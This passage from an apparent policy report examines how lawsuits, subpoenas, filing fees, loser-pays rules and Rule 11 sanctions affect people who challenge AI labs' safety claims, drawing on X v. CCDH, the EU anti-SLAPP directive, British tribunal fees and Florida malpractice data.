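X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in federal court in July 2023. CCDH, a nonprofit that monitors hate speech online, had published reports saying that X's practices helped hate speech and misinformation spread. Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* reports that X accused the group of violating its terms of service by collecting posts with a data-scraping tool, and of using the posts to scare off advertisers.

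X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. X didn't sue for defamation, so it didn't have to prove that the reports were false.

CCDH asked the court to dismiss the case on ordinary grounds and under the anti-SLAPP law. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed it on March 25, 2024, in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024). "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. He noted that X had filed a similar suit against Media Matters, another watchdog. He dealt with the computer-fraud claim separately because a state anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply to federal claims.

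X appealed, arguing that it was suing over unlawful access to its data and that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). CCDH answered that X was really suing over CCDH's reports, whatever legal claims it had chosen. It isn't clear whether the Ninth Circuit had ruled by early December 2026, so other researchers should be cautious about relying on Breyer's decision.

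The appeal matters to people whose AI safety tests violate a lab's terms of service. A lab that disliked a published jailbreak study could sue for breach of contract without having to claim that the study was wrong. Breyer looked beyond X's contract claim to its underlying grievance. Gurakar, writing with EFF, called the decision a win for transparency. If X's argument prevails, testers who break a company's terms to gather evidence will have less protection, and a lab's promise not to sue will matter more to them.

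Even with a law meant to end such cases early, CCDH waited almost eight months for the lawsuit to be dismissed, and then had to pay lawyers for an appeal.

### Europe's version, and its slow start

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) required member states to introduce similar protections by May 7, 2026. It covers researchers and nonprofits as well as journalists, and it treats safety as a matter of public interest, so someone who challenges a lab's safety claim should qualify.

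| | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can end the case early if | The company can't show that it will probably win | The company's claim is manifestly unfounded |
| Pause in discovery | Yes, with exceptions | Not required |
| Company pays the critic's lawyers | When the critic wins the motion | When the judge finds the suit abusive |
| Company sets money aside at the start | No | If the judge orders it |
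| Further penalty | None | A penalty or an equally effective measure |

The judge can order the company to set aside money, called *security for costs*, without first deciding who is right. If the company loses and the judge orders it to pay the critic's legal costs, the money is already there.

To avoid early dismissal, the company must support its claim well enough to show the judge that it isn't manifestly unfounded. The directive's costs and penalties apply only if the suit is at least partly unfounded and its main purpose is to prevent, restrict or punish public participation. A company with a sound legal claim is therefore safe from these penalties even if it sued out of spite. If the suit is abusive, the company can't avoid them by withdrawing it after the critic has spent her savings.

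A European researcher also gets some protection from abusive suits filed elsewhere. If an American lab brought an abusive suit in an American court against a researcher living in France, French courts would have to refuse to enforce the judgment, and she could sue the lab in France for her losses.

The directive's biggest gap is that it covers only cases with a cross-border element. An American lab suing a German researcher in Germany would count, but a German lab suing her there might not. Manaud says in *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive* that more than 90% of cases are domestic.

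States were free to go further, but most had trouble doing even the minimum on time. Manaud cites a nonprofit coalition's monitor, which found that none of the 27 member states had met the deadline, although Denmark had opted out and was not required to. The International Press Institute's statement *EU* (2026) cites the same monitor as finding that a handful had. On July 15 the European Commission began legal proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

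The laws that states did pass vary a lot. IPI says that Malta protects people only in cross-border cases, while Poland also covers domestic ones. Granchet (2026) explains in *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* that France adopted its rules by decree on April 30, which disappointed free-speech advocates. Scottish Legal News reports in *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections* that the legal scholar Justin Borg-Barthet told members of the European Parliament in November that several countries that met the deadline had done only the minimum.

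Austria's anti-SLAPP law was still a draft at the end of November. In a letter published in *Austria* (Komarova, 2026), press-freedom groups welcome the draft's coverage of domestic cases but object to its cap on penalties, which the government had cut from 100 times the value of the claim to three times. If a company sued a researcher for €20,000, the maximum penalty would fall from €2 million to €60,000. A company can also keep its risk low by claiming little money, since it may care more about getting a report withdrawn than about damages.

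### What would have helped Encode and the Midas Project

An anti-SLAPP motion wouldn't have helped either group, because OpenAI never sued them. The motion strikes legal claims, and a subpoena to someone outside the case isn't a claim against them. Without a motion, there is no pause in discovery and no fee award. The directive would probably not have helped even if the groups had been based in Europe, since it protects people only when a company has brought court proceedings against them. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed might not have helped either, because it covers suits and threats over a researcher's own work, not requests for their documents in a company's dispute with somebody else.

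The rules on subpoenas gave the groups better protection. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a recipient who objects in writing doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless the company persuades a judge to order it. The judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. A nonprofit can also argue that the First Amendment protects its donor list and internal discussions. Encode objected, and as far as Calvin's account shows, it never had to produce the messages.

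But objecting still requires a lawyer. Rule 45 lets a judge make the company pay a recipient's legal fees if the company didn't take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden, but the recipient has to go to court to get them. When a company sends a broad subpoena and then drops it, seeking the fees could cost a small group more than it would recover.

To cover this situation, a rule could require a company to get a judge's approval before it subpoenas a nonprofit or researcher for documents about their criticism of it. Another rule could make the company pay the recipient's reasonable costs, even if it later drops the request. Either rule would still let a company investigate a real conspiracy, as long as it asked narrow questions. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have happily answered that Musk didn't.

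## Up-front fees and loser-pays rules: British tribunals and Florida malpractice suits

Encode and the Midas Project faced legal costs because a company targeted them. Governments sometimes impose costs on challengers deliberately, to discourage weak claims. From 2013 to 2017 Britain charged workers a fee to take an employer to a tribunal, and from 1980 to 1985 Florida made the losing side in medical malpractice suits pay the winner's lawyers. Records from both periods show which claims disappeared and how the rest turned out.

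### £390 to ask for £900

Employment tribunals hear disputes over matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Bringing a claim was free until July 29, 2013. After that, taking a simple "type A" claim, such as one for unpaid wages, to a hearing cost a worker £390, and a more complex "type B" claim, such as one for discrimination, cost £1,200. Part was due on filing and the rest before the hearing. The government wanted users to bear some of the tribunals' costs, settle earlier and bring fewer weak claims. According to the 2017 judgment in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (reproduced in Employment Cases Update, 2017), the government's lawyers later couldn't explain how it had chosen the amounts.

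People with little money could apply for a waiver, but the test was strict. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, anyone with £3,000 in savings, including a partner's, normally had to pay in full, whatever their income. A woman who lost her job through discrimination could fail the test because of her redundancy payment. The government had expected about 77% of claimants to get at least some help. About 15% did in the first months of the scheme, rising to 29% by early 2016.

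Officials had forecast that demand would fall by 1% to 5% for every £100 charged, which implies a drop of at most 20% for type A claims. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017) found that type A complaints by individuals fell by 69% in the first year. Claims of all types by individuals fell by 66%, from about 54,000 to 18,000, and stayed down the following year. The ministry estimated that the improving economy alone would have reduced them by about 8%. *A Journey to Justice*, from Oxford University's Department of Economics, reports that claims more than doubled within a year after the court abolished the fees. This increase is further evidence that the fees had caused most of the fall.

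Type B complaints fell less, by 61%, although their fee was three times as high. The filing-threshold model explains the difference, since a fee matters in proportion to what the claimant stands to gain. In 2013 half of the successful claims for unpaid wages brought in £900 or less, so the type A fee was 43% of a typical award. The type B fee was about 25% of the typical award for race discrimination, which was £4,831 before fees were introduced.

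Small claims declined fastest within type B too. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims won less than £3,000. By 2015/16, only 8% did, and the median award had risen to £13,760. Tribunal judges also reported an especially large fall in claims that sought no money, such as those over rest breaks.

### Four wins where there had been sixteen

The success rate fell from about 16% of complaints just before the fees to 12% in their first year. It should have risen if the fees had kept out mainly weak claims. The table applies the ministry's outcome rates to its count of claims by individuals and scales the results so that the year before the fees has 100 claims. The figures are approximate because one claim can contain several complaints.

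| Outcome | Before the fees | First year of fees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant won | 16 | 4 | −73% |
| Settled or withdrawn | 64 | 21 | −67% |
| Claimant lost, or the tribunal struck out the claim | 21 | 9 | −56% |
| All claims | 100 | 34 | −66% |

A filter that removed only hopeless claims would have left all 16 winners, almost half of the remaining 34 claims. Even if the success rate had stayed the same, only about five winners would have remained and 11 would have disappeared. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, drew this inference from the ministry's figures. The fee reduced the number of claims without improving the success rate, which corresponds to the confirmed rate for curl's bug reports.

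The fall in the success rate has other possible explanations. The share of unsuccessful complaints was already rising before July 2013, and some of the later increase would probably have happened without the fees. The ministry concluded that outcomes had not changed significantly. A 2012 change in the law had also raised the length of service workers needed to claim unfair dismissal from one year to two, though this affected a fairly small part of the caseload.

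Strong claims might also have settled before anyone filed them, but mandatory conciliation can't explain the initial drop in the success rate. The rate had already fallen to 12% for complaints filed in the last three months of 2013, and it was spring 2014 when the government began requiring workers to contact Acas, a free conciliation service, before going to a tribunal. Some observers thought employers were delaying settlement to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

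The way the ministry counted failures may have mattered more. A tribunal had to dismiss a claim if the worker didn't pay the hearing fee or apply for a waiver, and the ministry's "unsuccessful" category included claims that a tribunal had struck out. Some of these may have been good claims from workers who could no longer afford to continue. If so, the claims that workers still brought were better than the ministry's figures suggest, but the fee also stopped additional valid claims.

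None of these explanations suggests that the fee deterred weak claims more than strong ones, and the government conceded in court that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead. Acas surveyed people who had neither settled nor filed a claim, and the most common reason they gave was that the fees put them off. More than two-thirds of the people who gave that reason said they couldn't afford the fees. Others said the fee was as much as their employer owed them, so even a worker sure of her case had little reason to file.

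### Why the court struck the fees down

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and on July 26, 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed them. The government had argued that nobody had proved the fees stopped anyone from bringing a claim, since people could cut other spending to pay. The court tested this argument on a hypothetical single mother with one child and a full-time job. By the government's own calculation, she would have to give up buying clothes, personal goods and any social life for two months to bring a type A claim. A type B claim would take three and a half months, longer than the three months workers usually have to file.

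The judges held that fees must be reasonably affordable for real households, and that even an affordable fee blocks access to justice if it makes a claim "futile or irrational", for example when the worker stands to win little more than the fee.

The court also rejected the economics behind the policy. The government had assumed in its impact assessment that a tribunal claim benefits only the people involved. The court answered that other employers and workers learn from rulings what the law means, and that employers obey the law partly because somebody might bring a claim. Similarly, if an outsider gets a lab to correct an overstated test result, other labs have a reason to check theirs. The court also pointed out that people have a right to bring arguable claims that turn out to be wrong.

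The government also hadn't shown that it needed fees this high. After waivers, they recovered only about 13% of the tribunals' costs, and the court noted that nobody had considered whether lower fees might raise more money by attracting enough additional claims. The higher fee for type B claims indirectly discriminated against women, who brought a larger share of type B claims than of type A claims.

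### Florida makes the loser pay

Florida's doctors pushed for the state's loser-pays rule to reduce weak malpractice suits. The rule applied to injuries after July 1980, and the legislature repealed it in October 1985. Whether it applied to a claim usually depended on the date of the injury, so insurers could close claims under the rule and claims outside it in the same month. Insurers also had to report every malpractice claim they closed, including those that never reached a court.

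Edward Snyder and James Hughes used these reports in two studies, published in 1990 and 1995. Their Florida data covered about 8,050 claims closed between October 1985 and June 1988, two-thirds of them under loser-pays, and they added national insurance data from the 1970s. *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) later tested the results on Florida claims closed from 1976 to 1989, excluding claims never filed in court.

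| | Snyder and Hughes: loser pays | Snyder and Hughes: each side pays its own | Helland and Yoon: loser pays | Helland and Yoon: each side pays its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the plaintiff dropped | 53.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 35.7% |
| Other claims that settled | 87.6% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 79.5% |
| Trials the plaintiff won | 21.6% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

In Snyder and Hughes's figures, about 107 of every 1,000 claims went to trial when each side paid its own costs, and plaintiffs won about 12 of those trials. Under loser-pays, about 57 went to trial, and plaintiffs still won about 12. The drop seems to have been mostly in trials that plaintiffs would have lost, as the rule's supporters had hoped.

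Helland and Yoon found the opposite effect on dropped claims and settlements. Under loser-pays, plaintiffs dropped slightly fewer claims, and fewer of the rest settled. The direction was the same in a sample closer to the original one. This fits the theory that loser-pays makes both sides bargain harder. But they agreed that plaintiffs won a larger share of trials. In their data, court wins rose from about 12 to 18 for every 1,000 filed claims.

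Plaintiffs' higher win rate under loser-pays may only mean that strong cases moved from settlement to trial, not that plaintiffs brought better claims. But Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that settlements also grew larger. If the strongest claims had simply moved to trial, the weaker ones left should have settled for less. They conclude that the claims plaintiffs chose to pursue must have been better overall.

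Hughes and Snyder compared awards using a standard statistical correction that estimates how the cases that reach trial differ from the rest. The correction depends on strong assumptions about those differences, so Helland and Yoon used a simpler method. They estimated that about a fifth of the cases that went to court under loser-pays would otherwise have settled, but they couldn't tell which. They therefore calculated the results twice, once without the largest fifth of the awards and once without the smallest fifth. The median award under loser-pays was between about $335,000 and $685,000 in 2011 dollars, higher in both cases than the $225,000 median when each side paid its own costs. The range for average awards was too wide to show whether they rose. Average settlements rose, but that result became inconclusive once Helland and Yoon allowed for the rule's effect on which claims plaintiffs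 dropped.

Higher awards could also mean that people with small, valid claims had given up, as they did in Britain. But win rates rose in Florida and fell in Britain, so better claims are a more plausible explanation in Florida. However, the insurers' reports include only patients who made a claim, and nobody counted the injured patients who had a good case but didn't claim because they were afraid of having to pay the doctor's legal bill.

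### The doctors change their minds

By 1985, the doctors who had asked for the rule wanted the state to repeal it. The Florida Medical Association said the rule had greatly increased legal spending, and pointed to a 1983 case that made national headlines, in which a doctor had to pay a multimillion-dollar fee for the plaintiff's lawyers. Snyder and Hughes also found that the rule increased spending, with the defense spending about $13,200 more, in 1980 dollars, on a case that went to trial and $7,600 more on one that settled. But Helland and Yoon found no clear increase.

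Doctors who won had trouble collecting their legal fees because many of the losing patients had little money and the law excused anyone who was insolvent or poor. In those cases, the rule worked more like one-way fee-shifting against doctors, who usually had insurance or assets, than like a rule that bound both sides.

Losing patients had to pay only if they had some money. In one case, described in an opinion of the Florida District Courts of Appeal (1985), the defendants asked for $14,077, which the trial judge called reasonable. The judge still refused to award it, reasoning that the law discriminated against patients who weren't poor and had a "chilling effect" on them. Chief Judge Ryder, writing for an appeals court, reversed a ruling of this kind, so the rule remained valid until the legislature repealed it.

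Some patients seem to have liked the rule. Helland and Yoon noticed a burst of lawsuits in August and September 1985 over injuries from the previous year, as if plaintiffs were hurrying to file before the repeal. In 1980, by contrast, plaintiffs had hurried to file before the rule began. Perhaps their lawyers had learned by 1985 that the rule helped people with strong cases and did little harm to people with nothing to lose.

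### Why the results differ

Neither government ran a controlled experiment, and the two policies differed in several ways, so the records can't show how much each difference mattered.

| | British tribunal fees | Florida's loser-pays rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Every claimant without a waiver | The loser, unless insolvent or poor |
| When | On filing and before the hearing | After the case ended |
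| Charge compared with a typical award | About 25% to 43% | Roughly 6% to 10% |
| Who judged the case beforehand | Often only the worker | Usually a lawyer with money at risk |
| Claimant's success rate | Fell | Rose |

The most important difference is probably the size of the charge relative to the amount at stake. Defending a malpractice trial in Florida cost about $60,000 on average in 2011 dollars, but average awards were between $570,000 and $930,000, so a patient with a good case could accept a small risk of owing $60,000. A British worker owed £900 had to pay £390 up front with no guarantee of winning.

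The timing of the financial risk also mattered. The British fee was due before the worker had seen the employer's evidence, and in 2013 the government also abolished a questionnaire that workers could use before filing to ask employers to explain unequal treatment. In Florida, a patient could start a suit, find out more and then decide whether to risk a trial. A fee for filing a challenge to a safety claim would work like the British fee, because the challenger would have to risk money before she had seen the lab's private evidence.

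Malpractice lawyers in the United States usually work for a share of the award and get nothing if they lose, so they have a strong incentive to turn away weak cases, which they can identify far better than their clients can. A £900 claim is too small to support a lawyer on those terms, and legal aid didn't generally cover employment disputes. Many British workers therefore had to guess their own chances in a complicated area of law, and a fee can do little to filter out weak claims if the people paying it can't tell which claims are weak.

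Both policies worked poorly when claimants had little money. Britain's up-front fees kept out people who had no cash but didn't qualify for a waiver, even if their cases were strong. Florida's loser-pays rule did little to deter people with no assets from filing weak suits, because they couldn't pay the other side's legal fees if they lost.

### A challenger with no damages to win

Someone who disputes a lab's safety claim, like the worker who wanted her rest breaks, usually stands to win no money. A researcher who thinks a lab has misread its biological tests has to decide whether getting the lab to correct its document is worth $390 of her own money. The British figures suggest that many people in her position would not bother.

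Florida's loser-pays rule would probably work worse for people challenging labs' safety claims than it did for patients. Suppose a small nonprofit can sue a lab and is 80% sure that the lab has broken its own safety framework. The case would cost the nonprofit $10,000 and the lab $100,000. If each side pays its own costs, the nonprofit should sue if a win is worth at least $12,500 to it. Under loser-pays, it has a 20% chance of owing $110,000 in all, so a win has to be worth at least $27,500. A patient with the same odds, the same legal bills and $570,000 at stake would sue under either rule.

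No lawyer would take the nonprofit's case for a share of the award either, so it would lack the expert screening that probably helped in Florida. It could ask a volunteer lawyer or another researcher to check its argument, but that person wouldn't have a financial stake in whether it was right.

The risk would also fall mainly on legitimate challengers. An established watchdog with a year's salaries in the bank could lose all that money, while a shell company that a rival set up to file accusations has no assets and could ignore the lab's legal bill. To make loser-pays work against the shell company, a court would have to demand money at the start, which would deter valid challenges as the British fees did.

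### Who holds the deposit, and when it goes back

In principle, the British fee was close to a refundable deposit, because tribunals could order a losing employer to repay it and appeal judges said they normally should. But many employers didn't pay what they owed. A government study from just before the fees were introduced found that only 49% of winning claimants received their full award, even after taking enforcement action, and 35% received nothing. Adams and Prassl (2017) calculated in *Vexatious claims* that most successful claimants could expect to lose money by paying the fee and pursuing their claim.

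The table shows how much the terms of a refund matter for a worker who is owed £900 and has to pay £390 in fees. It assumes that preparing the claim costs her nothing and that half of losing employers pay in full and the rest pay nothing.

| What happens to the £390 | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|
| She never gets it back | 87% |
| The employer must repay it if she wins, as in Britain | 60% |
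| The tribunal holds it and returns it if she wins | 46% |
| The tribunal holds it and returns it unless it finds her claim frivolous (5% risk) | 4% |

Having the tribunal hold the deposit helps, but changing the refund condition helps much more. If every claimant with a reasonable basis gets the money back, the deposit is in effect a sanction for baseless claims, paid in advance.

A regulator could use such a deposit for complaints about labs' safety claims. If the risk of the regulator wrongly finding the careful researcher's complaint frivolous is 1%, a $100 deposit would cost her $1 on average instead of $5. The regulator would also need a deadline, because otherwise California's attorney general could keep the deposit by staying silent, which would make it a fee. The state could return the money automatically after, say, 60 days without a finding.

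We can't tell from the British and Florida records how well a deposit this small would work, because neither government tried one or faced the mass-produced junk that small deposits should deter best. The British evidence, which concerns ordinary workers with one dispute each, is a good reason to keep any deposit low and make waivers simple. In the scheme's first months, officials granted only 28% of applications for help with the filing fee. By early 2016, after the ministry had shortened the form and stopped routinely asking for proof of income, they granted 66%.

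## Penalties reserved for frivolous claims: Rule 11 and the civil-rights fee standard

A deposit that a challenger loses only if her complaint is frivolous would spare people who are merely wrong, as long as reviewers can tell the difference. American federal judges have a lot of practice making this distinction. From 1983 to 1993, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required them to penalize anyone who filed a court paper without a reasonable basis. Since then, the penalty has been optional. In civil-rights cases, judges also follow a 1978 Supreme Court decision on when a losing plaintiff must pay the defendant's legal fees.

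### A duty to check before filing

Before 1983, a lawyer who signed a court paper certified that, as far as he knew, there was "good ground" for it. A judge could discipline him for willfully breaking the rule, but a sincere but careless lawyer had little to fear. *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (Hess, 1992) reprints the stricter text that took effect in August 1983. The signer now certified that he had made a "reasonable inquiry" and believed the paper was well grounded in fact and supported by existing law or a good-faith argument for changing it. He also certified that he wasn't filing it to harass anyone, cause delay or run up costs. A judge who found a violation had to sanction the signer, the client or both, and the sanction could include the other side's legal fees.

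*Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11*, an early defense of the change, argued that frivolous suits do harm even when they eventually fail, because they burden their opponents and obstruct other people who are trying to vindicate their rights. The rule's supporters hoped it would make lawyers stop and think before filing.

Many lawyers said Rule 11 made them check facts more thoroughly. Hess surveyed lawyers in Spokane, Washington, and 71% of the 41 who worked mostly in federal court said this. In similar surveys, 46% of lawyers in Northern California and 44% in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, said the same. But only 38% of that Spokane group thought the number of frivolous suits, defenses or motions had fallen.

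Spokane's state courts had almost the same rule but enforced it less. In 1990, federal judges there granted 29% of requests for sanctions and state judges 8%. A smaller share of state lawyers (49%) than federal lawyers said they checked facts more, yet the state lawyers were at least as likely to say that frivolous filings had fallen. Hess concluded that vigorous enforcement didn't seem to increase the benefits, while mild enforcement reduced some of the harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of lawyers' impressions and the two courts hear different kinds of cases.

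A duty to check would suit some challenges to safety claims. The graduate student who wrongly accused a lab of overstating its refusal rate could have asked the lab which model version it had tested. Asking would have been a reasonable inquiry even if the lab had not replied.

### Why civil-rights plaintiffs faced more risk

Three large studies examined how judges used the 1983 rule. A Third Circuit task force published its report in 1989. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, published *Rule 11* in 1991. Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Kahn Zemans followed in 1992 with a survey for the American Judicature Society. Hess compared the three studies' sanction rates with his own count for Spokane's federal court district.

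| Study | Evidence | Share of requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit task force | About 140 requests that judges decided from July 1987 to June 1988, plus surveys of judges and lawyers | 19% |
| Federal Judicial Center | 55,328 cases in five districts, plus a survey answered by 583 judges | 18% |
| Marshall, Kritzer and Zemans | Survey of lead lawyers in federal cases in the Fifth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits | 17% |
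| Hess | 6,841 cases filed in Eastern Washington from 1983 to 1990 | 17% |

Requests for sanctions were uncommon, and the Center expected them in 2% to 3% of cases. Its 18% sanction rate includes requests that judges never ruled on. When judges ruled, they imposed a sanction 27% of the time.

The studies disagree about civil-rights plaintiffs. In the Third Circuit, opponents requested sanctions against them roughly in proportion to their share of cases, but judges granted 45% of the requests against those with lawyers, compared with 9% for other plaintiffs with lawyers. The 45% rests on a small sample, since only about 25 of the 140 requests involved civil-rights cases. The Center found that opponents requested sanctions unusually often in civil-rights cases, at least about twice as often as in contract cases in four of the five districts, but that judges granted those requests at a rate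 roughly in line with other cases.

Either pattern makes it riskier to file a civil-rights case. The Center's figures show 57 sanctions in about 5,400 civil-rights cases, or one for every 95, compared with one for every 337 other cases. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the other cases included routine matters such as collecting unpaid student loans. It also counts sanctions against people without lawyers, who made up a large share of those sanctioned in civil-rights cases. But a plaintiff deciding whether to sue cares about her total risk, and that risk can be high despite a low grant rate if opponents ask for sanctions more often.

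### Claims that judges never saw

The Center concluded that judges hadn't used Rule 11 against reasonable arguments by civil-rights lawyers. Its researcher Thomas Willging read the files of the civil-rights cases that led to sanctions and found few, if any, in which the lawyer had plausibly argued in good faith for changing the law. Only 5% of the judges in the Center's survey thought the rule had impeded the law's development, and 80% thought its overall effect was positive.

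Lawyers gave a less reassuring account. Of Spokane's federal lawyers, 15% said fear of sanctions had led them to turn down a case with merit, and 23% said it had led them to leave out a claim or defense with merit. In Northern California, the figures were 14% and 15%. About a quarter of the Spokane lawyers were also less willing to bring civil-rights claims. Each Spokane percentage represents only six to ten people, and lawyers may overrate cases that no court has tested.

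Willging's findings and the lawyers' answers can both be right, because he read filed cases and the lawyers were describing cases they hadn't filed. Judges could have penalized only baseless papers and still frightened people with good claims. Tobias argues in *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11* that the rule especially disadvantaged civil-rights plaintiffs and their lawyers, who can be risk-averse because they lack resources.

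Lawyers had a personal reason to be cautious. In the Center's study, 14 of the 25 sanctions against civil-rights plaintiffs who had lawyers applied to the lawyer alone, and only one applied to the client alone. A nonprofit that wanted to sue a lab would probably need a volunteer lawyer, who would risk a penalty while working unpaid.

### When judges get it wrong

The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) also reviewed published appeals from 1984 to 1989. Appeals courts upheld 108 decisions to impose sanctions and reversed 69. In about 13 of those reversals, the appeals court found that the claim or defense the judge had penalized was correct.

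These figures don't measure how often judges mistook valid claims for frivolous ones. Courts are more likely to publish a reversal than a routine approval, and some people with valid claims may have paid the sanction without appealing. In the five districts that the Center studied case by case, appeals courts overturned four of the 12 sanctions they had reviewed, though many appeals were still pending. They didn't overturn any refusals to impose sanctions.

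A plaintiff's risk also depended on which judge she got. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in 57% of his rulings on whether to sanction, and another never did. The judges may have had different kinds of cases, but two other districts also showed significant differences between judges. A lawyer advising a client before filing couldn't know which judge would hear the case.

A small risk that a judge will wrongly call her claim frivolous could discourage the careful researcher from the filing-threshold model, who expects to gain $50 from her challenge. The median Rule 11 fee award in the five districts ranged from $1,000 to $3,776. At a 1% risk, a $3,776 award would cost her $38 on average, so she would still file. At 2%, it would cost her $76, so she wouldn't. Some awards reached $50,000, and a 1% risk of one that large would cost her $500 on average.

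Even when courts correctly refuse to penalize a plaintiff, the threat of a penalty can last beyond the end of his case. Judge Weis's appeals court opinion (1987) describes a company that defeated an employee's lawsuit and, more than two months later, demanded $11,000 in legal fees and expenses under Rule 11. The trial and appeals courts both refused because the employee had had reasonable grounds to sue.

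Some requests for sanctions were themselves frivolous. In the Center's survey, 38% of judges said half or more of the requests they saw were groundless. 63% of the federal lawyers in Spokane agreed that lawyers used Rule 11 to harass and intimidate their opponents. A lab with a large legal department could afford to make groundless requests routinely.

Most judges thought a simpler remedy, ruling promptly on motions to dismiss, was more effective against groundless suits than Rule 11. Regulators could similarly reject baseless complaints about safety claims quickly, without having to find that anyone misbehaved.

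### Twenty-one days to withdraw

The committee that oversees the rules of civil procedure considered the Center's findings and decided that critics of the 1983 rule had exaggerated real problems. It found that the rule had occasionally caused trouble for people with novel legal arguments and for people who needed the other side's evidence to support their claims. It also found that the rule gave people little incentive to abandon a claim after discovering it was wrong, since admitting the mistake might lead to a penalty.

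The version of Rule 11 that took effect in December 1993 made sanctions discretionary and introduced a *withdrawal period*. Florida Justice's *FRCP 11 Sanctions* explains that a party who wants sanctions must send her motion to her opponent and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the opponent withdraws or corrects the disputed paper in that time, the motion cannot be filed.

The committee also wanted judges to impose only what was needed to deter misconduct, and to use nonmonetary penalties more often. Under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can't impose a monetary penalty on a client who has a lawyer for a baseless legal argument. The judge must also describe the sanctioned conduct and explain the reasons for the sanction. A similar record would be valuable in any system for judging safety challenges, because outsiders could see whether reviewers kept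 calling the same kind of warning frivolous.

Another change would help people who suspect a problem but can't yet prove it. The committee's proposal, which Hess reprints, would let a party allege facts that are likely to have support after further investigation, as long as she identifies them as such. A researcher would still need some basis for her suspicion, such as contradictions in a lab's published test results, but she could say openly that she needed the private results to confirm it.

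The 1993 version seems to have eased many of the difficulties, but it also made bluffing safer. The fake accident victim suing Mary the shopkeeper can demand a settlement, wait for her lawyer's motion, and withdraw the suit within 21 days. He loses only his filing cost, while she has paid a lawyer to prepare the motion. Judges can still act without a motion, but after he drops the case, they can impose a money penalty on their own initiative only if they had already ordered him to justify his conduct. The withdrawal period works better for honest mistakes, because people who learn they are wrong can back out without a penalty.

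### Why a winning company usually pays its own lawyers

Rule 11 applies equally to both sides on paper, but American civil-rights law treats them differently. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1978). Rosa Helm had accused the company of racial discrimination, and the commission, a federal agency, eventually sued over her accusation. The company won because a new law let the agency sue only over "pending" charges, and the judge decided that Helm's was no longer pending. The company then asked the agency to pay its legal fees.

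The law allowed a judge to award fees to "the prevailing party" but set no standard for doing so. The Court had already held that a winning plaintiff should ordinarily receive them. The company argued that a winning defendant should too, while the agency argued that a winning defendant should receive fees only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. The Court rejected both positions and held that a winning defendant may recover fees if the suit was "frivolous, unreasonable, or without foundation", whatever the plaintiff's motive. The agency's reading of the new law had been wrong but reasonable, so the agency owed no fees.

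The Court favored plaintiffs because they enforce a policy to which Congress gave the highest priority, and because a defendant who loses has broken federal law. In challenges to safety claims, the second reason is strong if a lab has violated a law such as SB 53, and weaker if it made a debatable judgment about risk that a reviewer later rejected.

The justices also warned judges against hindsight. A plaintiff may sue with an honest belief and a good case, then lose because of facts that emerge later. Treating every loss as proof that the suit was unreasonable, they wrote, "could discourage all but the most airtight claims." This warning is especially relevant to challenges to a lab's safety claims, because the lab often has the facts that would prove the challenger wrong.

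A drawback of this standard is that an innocent company has to pay for its own defense against any suit that is wrong but reasonable. The Court reasoned that a fair process needs a vigorous defense as well as a vigorous prosecution, so it didn't require the company to prove bad faith to recover its fees. Leaving defendants with their own legal costs is easier to justify for a large AI lab than for a small developer who might settle a weak claim because she can't afford to fight it.

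The Court also thought the rule wouldn't encourage claims with little chance of success, since plaintiffs receive fees only if they win. Shavell's example mostly supports this. Making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's fees barely encouraged unlikely claims for the large award, but it made the small claim much more worthwhile. The rule therefore mainly helps people with fairly good cases and little money at stake, whom the British tribunal fees deterred.

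### Separating the baseless part from the rest

Many complaints combine strong and weak allegations, as the Midas Project's did. In *Fox v. Vice* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what a plaintiff owes when only some of his claims are frivolous. Ricky Fox ran for police chief of Vinton, Louisiana, against the incumbent, Billy Ray Vice, who anonymously threatened to publish damaging accusations if Fox stayed in the race. Fox won the election, then sued Vice under state and federal law.

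Fox later conceded that his federal claims were invalid. The trial judge called them frivolous and ordered him to pay $48,681, the full cost of Vice's defense so far, even though the state claims were still pending. Civil-rights groups, including the ACLU, argued that a defendant should receive fees only if the entire suit was frivolous. The appeals court had already rejected that rule because it would let a plaintiff add baseless claims without consequence as long as one claim was sound.

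The Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside. A defendant can recover only the costs he wouldn't have had without the frivolous claims. If Vice's lawyers would have questioned the same witnesses for the same time about the state claims, Fox owes nothing for that work. But if a frivolous claim forced a defendant to hire a more expensive specialist, the plaintiff might have to pay the difference.

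### One complaint under three rules

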